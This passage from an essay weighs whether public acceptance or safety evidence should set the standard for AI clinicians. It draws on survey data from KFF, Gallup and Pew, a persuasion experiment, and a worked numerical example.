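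Persuasive writing probably accounts for part of this. In a Chinese experiment with 240 participants, Liu, Wang and Peng varied how well an AI doctor argued for its diagnosis and how much it disclosed about matters such as its accuracy (*Understanding the Impact of AI Doctors’ Information Quality on Patients’ Intentions*). A better argument raised its perceived expertise by 1.1 points, and fuller disclosure by 0.4. Language models can argue convincingly for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. People in the Michigan study did respond strongly to accuracy, but the researchers had told them how accurate the AI was, and nobody tells patients that at home.

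People who use chatbots may gain confidence faster than skill. In KFF's May poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true health information from false when using it, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. Regular users might be better judges, but the poll didn't test how well they could tell the difference.

### Money, past treatment and country

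In a Gallup survey, 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year said they had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Yet lower-income Americans use chatbots for health less overall. In Pew's June survey, 28% of them did, compared with 48% of upper-income adults. Supporters of the comparative standard can fairly cite the Gallup figures, but Pew's suggest that chatbots have so far mostly given more information to people who already had plenty.

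Bad experiences with doctors can push people towards AI. In the Gallup survey, 21% of recent users said they had turned to it because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. But distrust of doctors can also extend to software. Bracic and colleagues cite research by Lee and Rich, focused on Black patients, that linked mistrust of medicine in general to mistrust of medical AI. A patient who feels that hospitals have treated people like her badly may doubt that a hospital's software will do better, particularly if it was trained on that hospital's records.

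Attitudes outside the United States look broadly similar, though few of the studies are directly comparable. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites a survey in hospitals across 43 countries in which most patients viewed AI favourably but preferred a physician to supervise it. That survey would have missed people who never reach a hospital, who might have the most to gain. In interviews reported by epocrates, 34 adults in Queensland, Australia, rated AI's potential benefit higher than their trust in how it would be used. They generally saw it as something for a clinician to consider rather than an independent decision-maker.

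### Whether acceptance should set the standard

One view is that the public should decide how good an AI clinician has to be, because patients bear the risk. Whether to delegate a decision depends partly on how bad a harm is, and no trial can measure that. If people mind an injury by software more than the same injury by a doctor, a regulator who ignores this replaces their values with her own. Public views also matter in practice, because people who distrust an AI may avoid the clinic that uses it or describe their symptoms badly.

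The other answer is that acceptance only limits what a health system can deploy, and that evidence of safety should set the standard. Otherwise a company could meet the standard by hiring a respected hospital to certify its product, or by making the software's explanations more persuasive. A majority could also deny treatment to people who want it. Suppose that 1,000 people have no doctor, 300 of them would accept an AI, and 10% of untreated patients suffer serious harm, compared with 2% of patients the AI treats. Banning the AI because the other 700 dislike it would mean serious harm to 24 more of the 300. If the AI instead seriously harmed 12% of its patients, allowing it because the 300 accept it would mean serious harm to 6 more of them than banning it.

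The second answer is better on whether a system is safe, because patients are poor judges of that. The first is right about which harms matter most and how much extra risk is worth taking for quicker or cheaper care. Regulators could ask the public about those trade-offs, for instance how many missed emergencies they would accept in return for same-day advice. Regulators can't work out what to require by asking people whether they trust AI.

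Individual patients should also be able to refuse care from an AI. Utah's renewal pilot lets them ask for a doctor instead, which protects someone who distrusts the software as long as a doctor is available soon.
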